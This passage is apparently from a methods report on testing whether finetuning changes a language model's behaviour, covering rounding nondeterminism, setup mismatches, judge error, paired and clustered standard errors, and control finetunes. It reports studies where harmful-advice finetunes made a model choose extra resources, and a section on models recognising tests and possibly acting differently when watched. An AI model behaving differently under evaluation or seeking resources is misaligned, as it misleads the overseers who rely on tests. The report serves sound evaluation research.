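Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 hardware arrangements, varying the type and number of processors and the batch size (the number of prompts processed together). For one small reasoning model, over 90% of replies on a mathematics test differed at some point between arrangements in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32, a more precise 32-bit format. On a set of 30 competition problems, that model's BF16 accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points across arrangements, compared with 1.7 points for a Qwen model that doesn't reason at length.

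The company's risk is smaller because rounding errors can change only one token in a one-letter answer, compared with thousands in a long reasoning text. If its 240 combinations are spread evenly between 20% and 80%, about 24 of them are within 3 points of even odds. In the worst case, rounding would decide all 24 at random, and two greedy runs of the same model would typically differ by about 1.4 points.

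The order of addition changes from one run to the next mainly because server load varies, according to an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, quoted in Willison (2025). A busy server puts more requests in each batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) likewise notes that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but the user can't control which batch a request joins.

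Sending requests one at a time doesn't guarantee identical replies either. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) did this and still found differences, which it attributes to caching. When two prompts begin with the same text, the software reuses its earlier computation on that text. The company's prompts share a lot of text, so the first prompt in a run may be computed slightly differently from the rest.

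Engineers can remove the effect of batch size by fixing the order of addition, but this slows the model. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical output in 1,000 runs of one model but lost about 61.5% of its processing speed, and a later version by another team reduced the loss to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) found in a test that a single request that needed repeatable output slowed a batch of 11 by 56%. Slowdowns of this size matter much more to a commercial service than to someone running a few thousand test prompts. *CoRun* (2026) proposes a simpler method, which pads every batch to a fixed shape.

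Yuan and colleagues recommend either sampling several runs and reporting error bars, or using FP32 for a single greedy run. They add that BF16 also makes sampled results more variable, though some of that extra variation may be ordinary sampling noise. Several of their FP32 results didn't vary at all between arrangements, which suggests that a fixed random seed was reproducing the same draws. In BF16, rounding errors would lead to different draws. A fixed seed is useful for checking code, but it doesn't make a before-and-after comparison more precise, because finetuning changes the probabilities, so the same seed can lead to a different reply.

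If the company does test at temperature zero, it should run every prompt several times and report how often the answer changes.

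## Keeping the rest of the test setup the same

The company has now fixed its questions, wordings, temperature and number of replies. Many other settings affect a reply, and a difference in any of them between the two runs can look like an effect of training. Kaplan's unmodified Qwen model, for example, gave aligned answers to the extra-resources questions 96% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 83% when it didn't. Someone who tested the starting model with reasoning on and the finetuned model with it off would report a 13-point fall even if the finetuning had done nothing.

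A control finetune catches only some of these mistakes. If both finetunes run under a different setup from the starting model, the mismatch cancels when the company compares the finetunes with each other. But it still distorts the measured change from the starting model, and looks like a general effect of further training. If only the model finetuned on the support transcripts runs under a different setup, the mismatch looks like an effect of the transcripts.

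### The text that reaches the model

A prompt usually contains more than the question. It may begin with a system prompt, and a chat template wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking. Some templates also insert a default system prompt or today's date if the developer doesn't supply one.

A mismatch in the system prompt can shift the answers to every question, even those unrelated to the training data. Even an identical setup can suit one model better than another. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test in which models work through a computer's command line. The data covered 17 models under six harnesses, the programs that set an agent's system prompt and tools. The harness's effect varied between models, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The company should run every model under the system prompt that its support assistant will use, then repeat the test with no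 system prompt. A change that appears only under the support prompt is a change in the assistant's behaviour at work, but it may not extend to other uses of the model.

The wrong chat template often produces obvious faults, such as replies that continue the user's message or never stop. A missing line break may change the probabilities even though the replies look normal. To rule this out, the company can print the exact token sequence each model receives for a few prompts and check that the sequences match. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which compares models trained with and without certain texts, went further by converting its test texts to tokens once and using the same tokens for every model.

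Each question should also start a new conversation. If the company asks all 40 in one chat, a model's early answers can influence its later ones, and the two models will soon have different histories. If the creative-answer rate rises or falls with a question's place in the run, earlier answers may be influencing later ones. History can also affect whether a model answers. Kaplan put 100 medical exchanges before each question, written as if the unmodified Qwen had given the advice. When the advice in all 100 was harmful, Qwen's extra-resources answers stayed within 1 point of those it gave after correct advice. But it often reasoned until it ran out of tokens, and it left 55 of 790 prompts unanswered, compared with none after correct advice.

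### Reasoning on and off

Users can often switch a model's reasoning off. Kaplan tested the same finetuned versions of Qwen with reasoning on and off. For each setting, the table shows how many points the rate of aligned answers on the extra-resources questions moved, compared with the control finetune on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
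| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75%, the same weights gave a 95% interval of −3.2 to +1.4 with reasoning on and −39.7 to −21.2 with it off. This model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

Kaplan then capped the reasoning at different lengths. In this experiment the software cut the model off at the cap and made it answer.

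| Reasoning tokens allowed | 0 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change at 75% harmful | −20.9 | −4.7 | −1.7 | −4.4 |
| Change at 100% harmful | −39.8 | −20.4 | −15.6 | −16.9 |
| Aligned answers, control finetune | 84.4% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 96.7% |

At 75% harmful, allowing 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the fall, even though the model usually hadn't finished reasoning by then. Without reasoning, the fall was 21 points in this run, 30 in the main experiment and 23 in a third run. Sampling noise could explain much of that spread, but the spread is still a good reason to compare figures only within the same run.

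The third run tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered by replacing it with 256 tokens of dots or of one repeated sentence. At 75% harmful, the fall was 15 points with either filler, compared with 23 with no reasoning and 5 with the model's own reasoning. The evidence that filler hides anything is weak, because only one of the four comparisons on the extra-resources questions had an interval that excluded zero.

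Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly right. One is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so finetuning mainly changed the model's direct answers. That would explain why even a string of dots might restore some of the old behaviour. Finetuning on the same answers with reasoning included would test this.

Alternatively, reasoning may bring back the behaviour the model learned in its original safety training. This fits the finding that real reasoning hid more of the change than filler did. It also fits the content of the reasoning, which was aligned about as often as the answers. Misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies, so the model rarely reached a bad conclusion and then concealed it.

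The remaining explanation is a ceiling effect, since reasoning pushed even the control close to 100%. Kaplan argues that this can explain only part of the result, and a rough calculation supports him. With reasoning off, the 75% finetune gave aligned answers 57.4% of the time and the control 87.8%, so the finetune's odds of an aligned answer were about 5.3 times lower. With reasoning on, the control scored 96.6%, and the same reduction in odds would have put the finetune about 12 points below it, but the actual gap was about 1 point.

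Kaplan advises testing reasoning models with reasoning on and off and reporting the difference, because operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. Kaplan also regards the results with reasoning off as the ones that show what training did, which is sensible when the training data contain no reasoning, as with the support transcripts. But the company's customers will see only one of the two settings, so its main result should use that one.

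Reasoning doesn't always have such a large effect. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) switched reasoning on and off in 11 models and scored their replies for what it calls warm restraint. Reasoning raised the score in three models and didn't significantly lower it in any. Scores were much lower with reasoning only in comparisons between separately trained reasoning and chat models, which differ in much more than that setting. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models agreed with one another about equally in both modes (0.78 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). These results don't contradict Kaplan's, because neither study tested whether reasoning hides the effect of a finetune.

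Recording only that reasoning was on is also too vague. In the moral-judgment study, average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. The company should log the number of reasoning tokens in each reply and set the same length limit for every model. If the limit is too low, whichever model writes more will have more unfinished replies.

In the main experiment, when Qwen used all 8,000 tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the reply and asked again, up to three times. The later experiment cut off long reasoning instead, and a fall of about 4 points was detectable at 75% harmful even with 4,096 tokens. Replies that hit the limit looked somewhat less aligned than those that finished, so discarding them had probably removed some of the change. The company should handle replies that hit the limit the same way for all its models and report how many each model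 produced.

### Servers and model versions

Results differed by up to about 3 points between Kaplan's server instances, which were separate rented machines running the same software. These gaps may come partly from a switch to a different type of graphics processor after the first experiment. An error of that size would be serious for a company looking for a 4-point effect.

Differences between instances also weaken some of Kaplan's own results. Most of the finetunes tested with reasoning on ran on different instances from the control, so the true size of the 1.2-point fall at 75% could be zero or 4 points. The tests with reasoning off compared models on the same instance, so these differences can't explain the 30-point fall.

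The best protection is to interleave the runs. The company puts the requests for the starting model, the finetuned model and the control into one list, shuffles it, and sends everything to one server. If the server slows down or changes its behaviour halfway through, the change affects all three models about equally. If the company tests one model on Monday and another on Tuesday, the whole effect of any change between those days will appear as a difference between the models.

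Interleaving works only if the models also run in the same way. Each of Kaplan's finetunes was a small set of added weights, so one server could hold the original model and load the additions beside it. If a company compresses its finetuned model to save memory but tests the starting model uncompressed, it will measure the combined effect of finetuning and compression.

Repeating a run on the same machine won't reveal such a mismatch. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* scored its main models twice and got identical results, which is a good check on repeatability. But some of its models used a different program to calculate attention, a central step in these models, and the repeated runs can't show whether the two programs give the same results. Running the starting model with both programs would show whether they do.

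When a provider hosts the model, the version can change without warning. Kaplan cites an audit by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. If the company had measured its starting model before such an update and its finetuned model afterwards, it would have attributed the update's effects to the transcripts.

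The company should request a dated version where the provider offers one, and record any version identifier returned with each reply. It should also measure the starting model again alongside the finetuned one instead of reusing old results. If the provider has withdrawn the starting model, the old replies may be the only baseline left, and the company can't separate the effect of finetuning from the effect of any update.

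### Scorer errors that cancel and errors that don't

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a scorer's mistakes with two rates. For the company's test, let s be the share of creative answers that the scorer correctly labels creative, and f the share of all other replies that it wrongly labels creative. Then

measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

If s and f are the same for both models,

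measured change = (s − f) × true change

Suppose s is 90% and f is 30%. If there is no true change, the measured change is zero, however biased the scorer is. But a true rise from 50% to 60% is measured as a rise from 60% to 66%, so the scorer's errors hide 4 of the 10 points. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel if it rates both models in the same way. Consistent rating does protect against false changes, but real changes will still look too small.

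Kaplan's scorer for medical advice labelled every correct answer safe, but it labelled only 77% of known harmful answers as harmful. If it did equally well on the model's own answers, the harmful finetune's measured rate of 54% harmful answers would mean a true rate of about 70%.

The greater danger is that finetuning changes s or f. Suppose both models give creative answers half the time, and the scorer wrongly labels 5% of their other answers creative. It recognises 95% of the starting model's creative answers but only 85% of the finetuned model's, because support-style answers are short and the scorer relies partly on enthusiasm to recognise creative ones. The measured rate then falls from 50% to 45%, although the preference hasn't changed.

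Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, finetuned four small models on ordinary tasks, then tested them on 1,840 harmful requests. In an extreme case, one Qwen model finetuned on multiple-choice science questions often replied with a single character. An automated judge labelled many of these replies unsafe, though a single character can hardly help anyone do harm. The model had lost the ability to answer properly, but the labels made it look less safe.

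A high overall accuracy doesn't rule out such a problem. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) explains that the difference in net error between the two groups biases a comparison. Suppose a scorer is 95% accurate on both models, but all its errors before finetuning are false creative answers, 5 per 100 replies, and all its errors afterwards are missed creative answers, also 5 per 100. The measured rate of creative answers will then fall by 10 points even if the true rate stays the same.

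To reduce these risks, the company should remove model names from all the replies, shuffle them together, and score them in one batch with the same judge and instructions. Hiding which model wrote each reply prevents a human scorer's expectations from affecting the labels, though a clipped style may still reveal which replies came from the finetuned model. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that restructuring a judge's prompt in effect creates a new measuring instrument. If the company improves the prompt partway through, it has to score every reply again.

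Someone should then label a random sample of replies from each model by hand, without seeing the scorer's labels. For each model, the company counts the replies the scorer wrongly labeled creative, subtracts the creative replies it missed, and divides by the sample size. It then compares the results between models. With 100 replies per model and 5% of labels wrong, the standard error of the difference between models is about 3 percentage points. That sample is large enough to catch a severe problem but not a small one. Using 400 replies per model would halve the standard error. Kaplan's check covered 60 replies, chosen to include every kind of question and answer. The scorer's labels matched the reviewers' on 96% of the replies that took a clear position, but the sample was too small to compare error rates between finetunes.

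The company could also use the hand labels to estimate s and f separately for each model and correct the measured rates. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* tried a similar correction. The correction moved the result in the right direction, but the interval was too wide for it to replace rating the replies directly.

### How much of the noise comes from the scorer

Two of the studies seem to disagree about how much scorers matter. In Kaplan's data, the scorer caused 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. Kaplan concludes that adding questions would improve precision more than using a better scorer. In Messing's safety test, the choice of judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and Messing recommends using several judges.

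Kaplan had one judge score the same replies twice, so the 2% to 16% reflects only that judge's inconsistency with itself. Messing's 43.8% reflects disagreement between three judges about the average safety score. A judge that is always more lenient than the others raises Messing's figure but doesn't affect Kaplan's. This constant leniency also can't create a false change between two models if the same judge scores both.

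Some disagreement between judges could still affect a before-and-after test. In Messing's data, disagreement about particular replies accounted for a further 16.7% of the variance. The starting and finetuned models write different replies. If the finetuned model's replies are shorter, a judge that marks down brief answers may give lower scores after finetuning while another judge's scores stay the same. Messing acknowledges that the analysis doesn't measure how judges' ratings vary with the model under test.

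The company should therefore have a second judge, from a different model family, score all the replies, and compare the two estimates of the *change*. Kaplan did this with a judge that rated replies from 1 to 7, and it confirmed the large falls on the extra-resources questions after harmful training. But the two scorers disagreed about a smaller effect, and a conclusion about an effect that small should not depend on one scorer. When Qwen had been finetuned on correct advice and answered without reasoning, the first scored it 5 points above the unmodified model and the second scored it slightly below.

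### When a model recognises a test

Customers rarely ask a support assistant whether it would rather write a limerick or fix a script, so a model may recognise the question as a test. If the model answers differently when it recognises a test, finetuning could change its test answers by changing how often it recognises tests, even if the preferences it states to ordinary users stay the same. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

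Training can affect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) reports that about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often one model mentioned being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) followed two sizes of the same model through training. After supervised finetuning, the share of replies with some sign of awareness rose from below 1% to between 3% and 4%. Nearly all of that rise consisted of signs that the judge called weak or ambiguous, and explicit signs became slightly rarer, so the rise is weaker evidence than it looks.

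It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested it had recognised a possible test, and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the more obviously dangerous tasks may also have looked more like tests. Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which recognition had little effect.

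Counting a model's remarks about being tested can also mislead readers about how often it recognizes tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The rate at which the model identified tests when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% in version 4.5 to 45.5% in version 4.6, but its spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

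To measure recognition, Kaplan had two AI judges rate how test-like each question looked. The average rating was 6 out of 7. Across the 30 extra-resources questions, this rating had almost no correlation with the size of the change after finetuning. That is mildly reassuring, but with only 30 questions the true correlation could be as high as about 0.36. Kaplan also had no questions from real users for comparison.

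The other measure was how often the reasoning mentioned a test. The rate was 11% to 15% for the unmodified Qwen and all its medical finetunes, so a change in these mentions can't explain the medical results. It was 34% after training on risky financial advice. It was highest, at 75%, for the unmodified model with 100 harmful exchanges in the prompt, and those exchanges hadn't changed the model's answers at all. After seeing the data, Kaplan narrowed the list of words that counted as a mention, and he treats these figures as exploratory.

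The company can add some questions that read like ordinary requests. For example, a customer could say they need both a limerick and a corrected script, and ask which one the assistant would rather take on. If the finetuned model's preference changes on the formal questions but not on these, it may be because the model recognizes the formal questions as tests, or because the wording differs. If the preference changes equally on both, recognition is a less likely explanation, unless the model recognizes the disguised questions as tests too.

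## Calculating the change and its uncertainty

The company now has 2,400 scored replies from each model. Suppose creative answers make up 50% of the starting model's replies, 58% of the finetuned model's and 55% of the control's. The share rises by 8 points from the starting model to the finetuned one. Working out how much chance could have shifted that figure is harder, and the most obvious method gives error bars little more than half as wide as they should be.

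### The calculation in order

This table shows the results for one of the 40 questions.

| | Wording 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative answers before, out of 10 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 50% |
| Creative answers after, out of 10 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 60% |
| Change in points | +20 | 0 | +20 | +10 | +10 | 0 | +10 |

The full analysis has four steps:

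1. Average the ten replies to each wording, separately for each model.
2. Subtract the "before" average from the "after" average for each wording.
3. Average the six differences, which gives one change per question.
4. Average the 40 changes, and divide their standard deviation by √40 to get the standard error.

In the company's data, the 40 changes average 8 points and have a standard deviation of 15.54 points. The standard error is 15.54 ÷ √40 = 2.46 points, and the 95% interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 2.46, or 3.2 to 12.8 points.

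Averaging in stages gives every wording and every question equal weight. If a server error had lost half the replies to one wording, pooling all the replies would have given that wording too little weight.

### Why pairing helps

Some questions get the creative answer much more often than others, whichever model answers them. Subtracting within each question removes those differences. Miller shows the benefit with a formula for the variance (the square of the standard error):

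variance of the change = (variance before + variance after − 2 × covariance) ÷ number of questions

The covariance measures how far the two models' scores rise and fall together from question to question. In the company's data, the question averages have a standard deviation of 22 points for both models, and the two sets correlate at 0.75. In proportions, where 22 points is 0.22, each variance is 0.0484 and the covariance is 0.75 × 0.0484 = 0.0363:

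(0.0484 + 0.0484 − 2 × 0.0363) ÷ 40 = 0.000605, a standard error of 2.46 points

Without the covariance term, the standard error would be 4.92 points and the interval would run from −1.6 to 17.6. Without pairing, the company would need 160 questions instead of 40 to get the same precision.

Miller understates the gain from pairing in an example where two models' scores each have a variance of 1/12 and correlate at 0.5. Miller says that pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. The formula gives 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, a cut of one half.

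Wang compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 programming tasks. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference between them. A paired analysis gave a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7, just below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score to 3.5, because most of the noise between these two models came from sampling. But an average over checkpoints describes a stretch of training, and the company wants to know about one finished model.

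### Why sixty replies are not sixty independent results

The obvious method treats all 2,400 replies from each model as independent. The variance of a single yes-or-no reply is at most 0.25, so the standard error would be

√(0.25 ÷ 2,400 + 0.25 ÷ 2,400) = 1.44 points

and the interval would be 5.2 to 10.8. This is too narrow if the company wants to draw conclusions about creative and technical tasks in general. Suppose finetuning made the model keener on limericks but not on other creative tasks. All 60 replies to the limerick question would reflect that, and they would say almost nothing about whether the model also prefers designing a poster to sorting a spreadsheet.

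Statisticians call such a group of related results a cluster, and clustered standard errors allow for the relation. Miller computed them for three tests:

| Test | What forms a cluster | Clustered ÷ naive standard error |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about the same passage | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One maths problem in several languages | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about the same passage | 1.10 |

MGSM is the closest to the company's test, because translating a question is much like rewording it. For paired data, Miller's clustered formula multiplies together the differences within each cluster. With 40 questions and the same number of replies to each, this gives a standard error within about 1% of the one from the four steps above.

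Collecting more replies makes the naive method worse. With 100 replies to each wording instead of 10, the naive standard error would fall to 0.46 points, but the correct one would fall only to 2.17. Messing found a similar problem when AI judges scored matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model replies. In simulations, naive 95% intervals contained the true value reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The intervals narrowed around the result for one judge and one wording, which differed from the average over all judges and wordings.

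### Where the standard error comes from

The four steps produce the right standard error without any model of the noise. A formula is still useful, because it shows which part of the design limits the precision. Assume for now that each question has its own six wordings. The measured change for one wording of one question is then the sum of four parts:

measured change = average change + question effect + wording effect + sampling noise

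The question effect is how much more or less finetuning shifts the model's preference on this question than on the average question, and its variance is *a*. The wording effect is the additional difference due to this particular wording, and its variance is *b*. The difference between one reply from each model has sampling variance *c*, which averaging K replies from each model reduces to *c* ÷ K.

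Averaging over Q questions and W wordings shrinks each part by the number of independent values it contains. There are Q question effects, Q × W wording effects and Q × W × K pairs of replies. The parts are independent, so their variances add:

variance of the mean change = a/Q + b/(QW) + c/(QWK)

| Source | Variance | Divided by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: questions change by different amounts | 0.0144 | 40 | 0.000360 |
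| b: wordings of a question change by different amounts | 0.0225 | 240 | 0.000094 |
| c: sampling noise | 0.36 | 2,400 | 0.000150 |
| Total | | | 0.000604 |

The square root of the total variance is 0.0246, or 2.46 points. About 60% of that variance comes from differences between questions, which more replies can't reduce.

To estimate the three variances, the company starts with *c*. For each wording and model, it multiplies the share of creative answers by the share of other answers, then by 10/9, because a variance calculated this way from ten replies is slightly too low on average. It averages these values for each model and adds the two averages to get *c*. The changes under different wordings of a question should have a variance of b + c/10, so the company subtracts c/10 to get *b*. The 40 question changes should have a variance of a + b/6 + c/60, so it subtracts b/6 + c/60 to get *a*.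 With only one reply per wording, as in the study by Romanou and colleagues, the company could not separate *b* from *c*.

Wang shows that sampling noise can be estimated more precisely from question-level results than by the simpler method of running the whole test several times and taking the standard deviation of the results. In a simulated test with 100 questions and five runs, the question-level estimate varied about 500 times less than the one based on the five totals. Repeated runs also use the same questions each time, so the spread between them doesn't measure how much a different set of questions would have changed the result.

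### Resampling whole questions

The bootstrap estimates a standard error by repeatedly drawing new datasets from the existing one. The company draws 40 questions at random from its original 40, with replacement, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the wordings and both models' replies with each question. It then calculates the average change for the new dataset and repeats the process until it has 10,000 results. The standard deviation of these results is the standard error, and the range spanned by the middle 95% of them is the 95% confidence interval.

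Drawing individual replies instead of whole questions would again give the naive error of about 1.4 points. Drawing separate sets of questions for the starting and finetuned models would break the pairing and give an error of about 4.9 points.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, and here it would only reproduce the 2.46 points. It is more useful for results whose uncertainty has no convenient formula, such as the change in creative answers as a share of answered replies, where finetuning can alter both counts. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that can resample whole clusters and run paired tests. The paired tests treat each item as independent, so the company should supply one averaged score per question for each model.

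### When six templates serve every question

The company wrote six sentences and used all of them for every question, so they are templates shared by the whole test. If finetuning has an unusually large effect under one template, it has that effect on all 40 questions, and adding questions won't average it out. Suppose the average changes are:

| Template | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Formal ("Kindly indicate…") | +18 |
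| Plain question | +10 |
| Conditional ("If you could do only one…") | +10 |
| Keeping a task | +7 |
| Command | +3 |
| Casual ("So, which of these…") | 0 |

These six numbers have a variance of 0.00396. Sampling noise and the wording effects specific to each question would account for (0.0225 + 0.036) ÷ 40 = 0.00146. The remaining 0.0025 is the template-by-training variance, or a standard deviation of 5 points. If the templates had no effects of their own, a spread this wide would appear about 2% of the time.

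Averaging divides this variance by 6, the number of templates:

0.000604 + 0.0025 ÷ 6 = 0.001020, a standard error of 3.19 points

The interval widens to 1.7–14.3. Even with thousands of questions, the standard error couldn't fall below 2.04 points. Neither the four-step calculation nor the question bootstrap includes the template error, because a template effect shifts all the questions together, which doesn't increase the spread between them.

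A bootstrap can include it by drawing questions and templates separately. The method in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) puts the data in a grid, draws rows and columns independently, and keeps the cells where they cross. If a draw contains one row twice and one column three times, the data in their shared cell count six times (*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects*, 2018). Owen cites a proof by McCullagh that no bootstrap is exact for such data. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) describes the method's results as mildly conservative, meaning the intervals are slightly too wide. With the company's variances, the method would give a standard error of about 3.7 points on average instead of 3.19.

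Six templates are also too few to estimate the template variance well. The standard deviation of the six averages is 6.3 points, but its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 15. The 1.7-to-14.3 interval treats the template variance as known. A standard correction for estimating it replaces the multiplier 1.96 with about 2.2, which widens the interval to roughly 1 to 15.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how often 95% intervals contain the true score when the data come from few sources. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 maths problems from only ten templates. Intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score 51% of the time, and a bootstrap over templates raised this to 85%. With programming tasks from four software repositories, the figure for a bootstrap over repositories was 82%. The company's intervals should fall short of 95% by less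 than those in the maths test, where templates explained about three quarters of the variance in success rates. To correct the shortfall, Qiu estimates the variance between sources from other data. The company could do this by pooling template-by-training variances from earlier finetunes tested with the same kind of wordings.

### Wordings as a random sample or a fixed list

Whether the template variance belongs in the interval depends on what the company wants to claim.

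| Claim | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| These 40 questions in these six wordings | 1.22 | 5.6 to 10.4 |
| Similar questions in these six wordings | 2.46 | 3.2 to 12.8 |
| Similar questions in similar wordings | 3.19 | 1.7 to 14.3 |

Only sampling noise matters for the claim in the top row, because a repeat of the test would use the same prompts. NIST calls performance on the same questions benchmark accuracy, and performance on similar questions generalized accuracy. The usual standard error across questions is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

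A set of wordings is fixed if no others matter. If the support software always asks the model to choose tasks with one of six stored prompts, the company wants to know the average across those six, and differences between them aren't errors. But if customers can ask in their own words, the company should treat the six as a random sample of many possible wordings. Messing treats questions and wordings as random for this reason, but treats temperature as fixed because researchers choose it deliberately.

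However, the company chose its six sentences deliberately rather than at random, including some that resemble the support transcripts and some that don't, as an earlier section recommended. The bottom row therefore depends on the assumption that the six are typical of how people ask. It would be sensible to also report the average change separately for the support-like wordings and for the others.

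### Fitting everything in one model

A mixed-effects model estimates the change and all the variances together. It combines fixed effects, which are particular quantities of interest such as the average change, with random effects, which vary across a population of questions or wordings. Messing's model also includes judges and temperatures. A version for the company's test would be:

score of one reply = overall average + model + question + wording + question×wording + question×model + wording×model + remaining effect of this combination + sampling noise

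The "model" term is fixed and gives the average change. Pairing removes noise because the terms for question, wording and question×wording are the same before and after finetuning, so they cancel when the company subtracts. The question×model term has an independent value for each model. The difference between two such values has twice the variance of one, so *a* is twice the question×model variance. Likewise, the template-by-training variance is twice the wording×model variance.

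Messing fits such models with lme4, a package for the statistical language R. In his safety and political-ideology applications, naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those from the full model, so the correct error bars were two to three times as wide. In the safety test, most of the variance missing from the naive standard errors came from the disagreement between judges described earlier. The company's gap is similar in size, since 1.44 is 55% smaller than 3.19, but it has other causes.

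Including variation between set-ups can change conclusions. On the programming leaderboard that Messing reanalysed, the published intervals reflected only repeated runs of the same tasks, and they separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing also included differences between tasks and between the programs that ran the models, no pair was clearly separated.

The company shouldn't copy Messing's formula for the variance of an average score, because that formula includes differences between questions that cancel in a paired change. It should also distrust an estimate of exactly zero for the template variance, because with six templates this can easily happen even when the true variance is substantial.

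A generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM, suits yes-or-no answers better, because it works with odds and so can't predict rates below 0% or above 100%. NIST tested GLMMs on data from 22 leading language models, and they gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, though they require more assumptions. GLMMs also estimate the difficulty of each question and separate the sources of variance, according to the full report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026). For example, the language models averaged about 83% on both a table-reading task and a logic task, but on the table-reading task their answers to the same question were more consistent and their scores differed more from one question to the next. The company would have to convert a GLMM's result from odds to percentage points before comparing it with the 8-point rise.

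A mixed model is worth using when the data are unbalanced or the company needs a separate estimate of each variance. For a balanced test with one main result, the four steps plus a term for shared templates are easier to check.

### Tests with few questions

The multiplier 1.96 assumes that the average change follows a bell curve and that the data give a good estimate of its spread. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) used simulated data with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions to test intervals built with this multiplier. The 95% intervals for a single model contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. When a model gets every question right, both methods give an interval of zero width.

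Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a broad range of possible scores and narrow it using the data. They provide code, but the paired version requires one yes-or-no result per question, and the company has an average over 60 replies. These averages take many values and rarely reach 0% or 100%, so the normal method should work better for the company than in those simulations.

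A simple improvement is to replace 1.96 with the multiplier from the t distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from few questions. The multiplier is 2.02 for 40 questions, which makes the main interval 3.0 to 13.0, and 2.26 for ten questions. This correction doesn't help much if a few questions produce nearly all the change.

The library by Chandrahas includes a sign-flip test, which doesn't require the changes to follow a bell curve. It assumes that, if finetuning had no effect, each question's change would have been equally likely to have the opposite sign. The test flips the signs in every possible pattern, or in a large random selection of them, and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. With five questions there are only 32 patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 6%,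 and the test can't reach the 5% level however large the change.

### Subtracting the control

To isolate the effect of the transcripts' content, the company repeats the four steps with the control in place of the starting model. The control rose by 5 points, so the difference is 3 points. If this difference varies between questions and wordings as much as the original change did, its standard error is again 2.46 points and the interval is −1.8 to 7.8. This interval includes zero, so the content of the transcripts has no detectable effect. If the company treats the six templates as a random sample, with the same template variance as before, the interval widens to −3.3 to 9.3.

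Testing each model against the starting model and comparing which changes are statistically significant would be a mistake. The finetuned model's rise (interval 3.2 to 12.8) and the control's (0.2 to 9.8) are both significant. If the control had risen by 4.5 points instead, its interval would have included zero, and the company might have concluded that only the transcripts had an effect. But the difference between the two models would have been only 3.5 points, with an interval of −1.3 to 8.3, which also includes zero.

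None of these intervals accounts for differences between training runs. Wang points out that a sampling seed affects each reply separately, so its effects average out over questions, while a training seed changes the whole model and can shift all the answers together. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, as in the earlier example, comparing one finetuned model with one control adds 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018 to the variance. The standard error rises to 4.9 points, and the interval for the effect of training on such transcripts becomes −6.6 to 12.6 points.

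### Plotting the change by question and by wording

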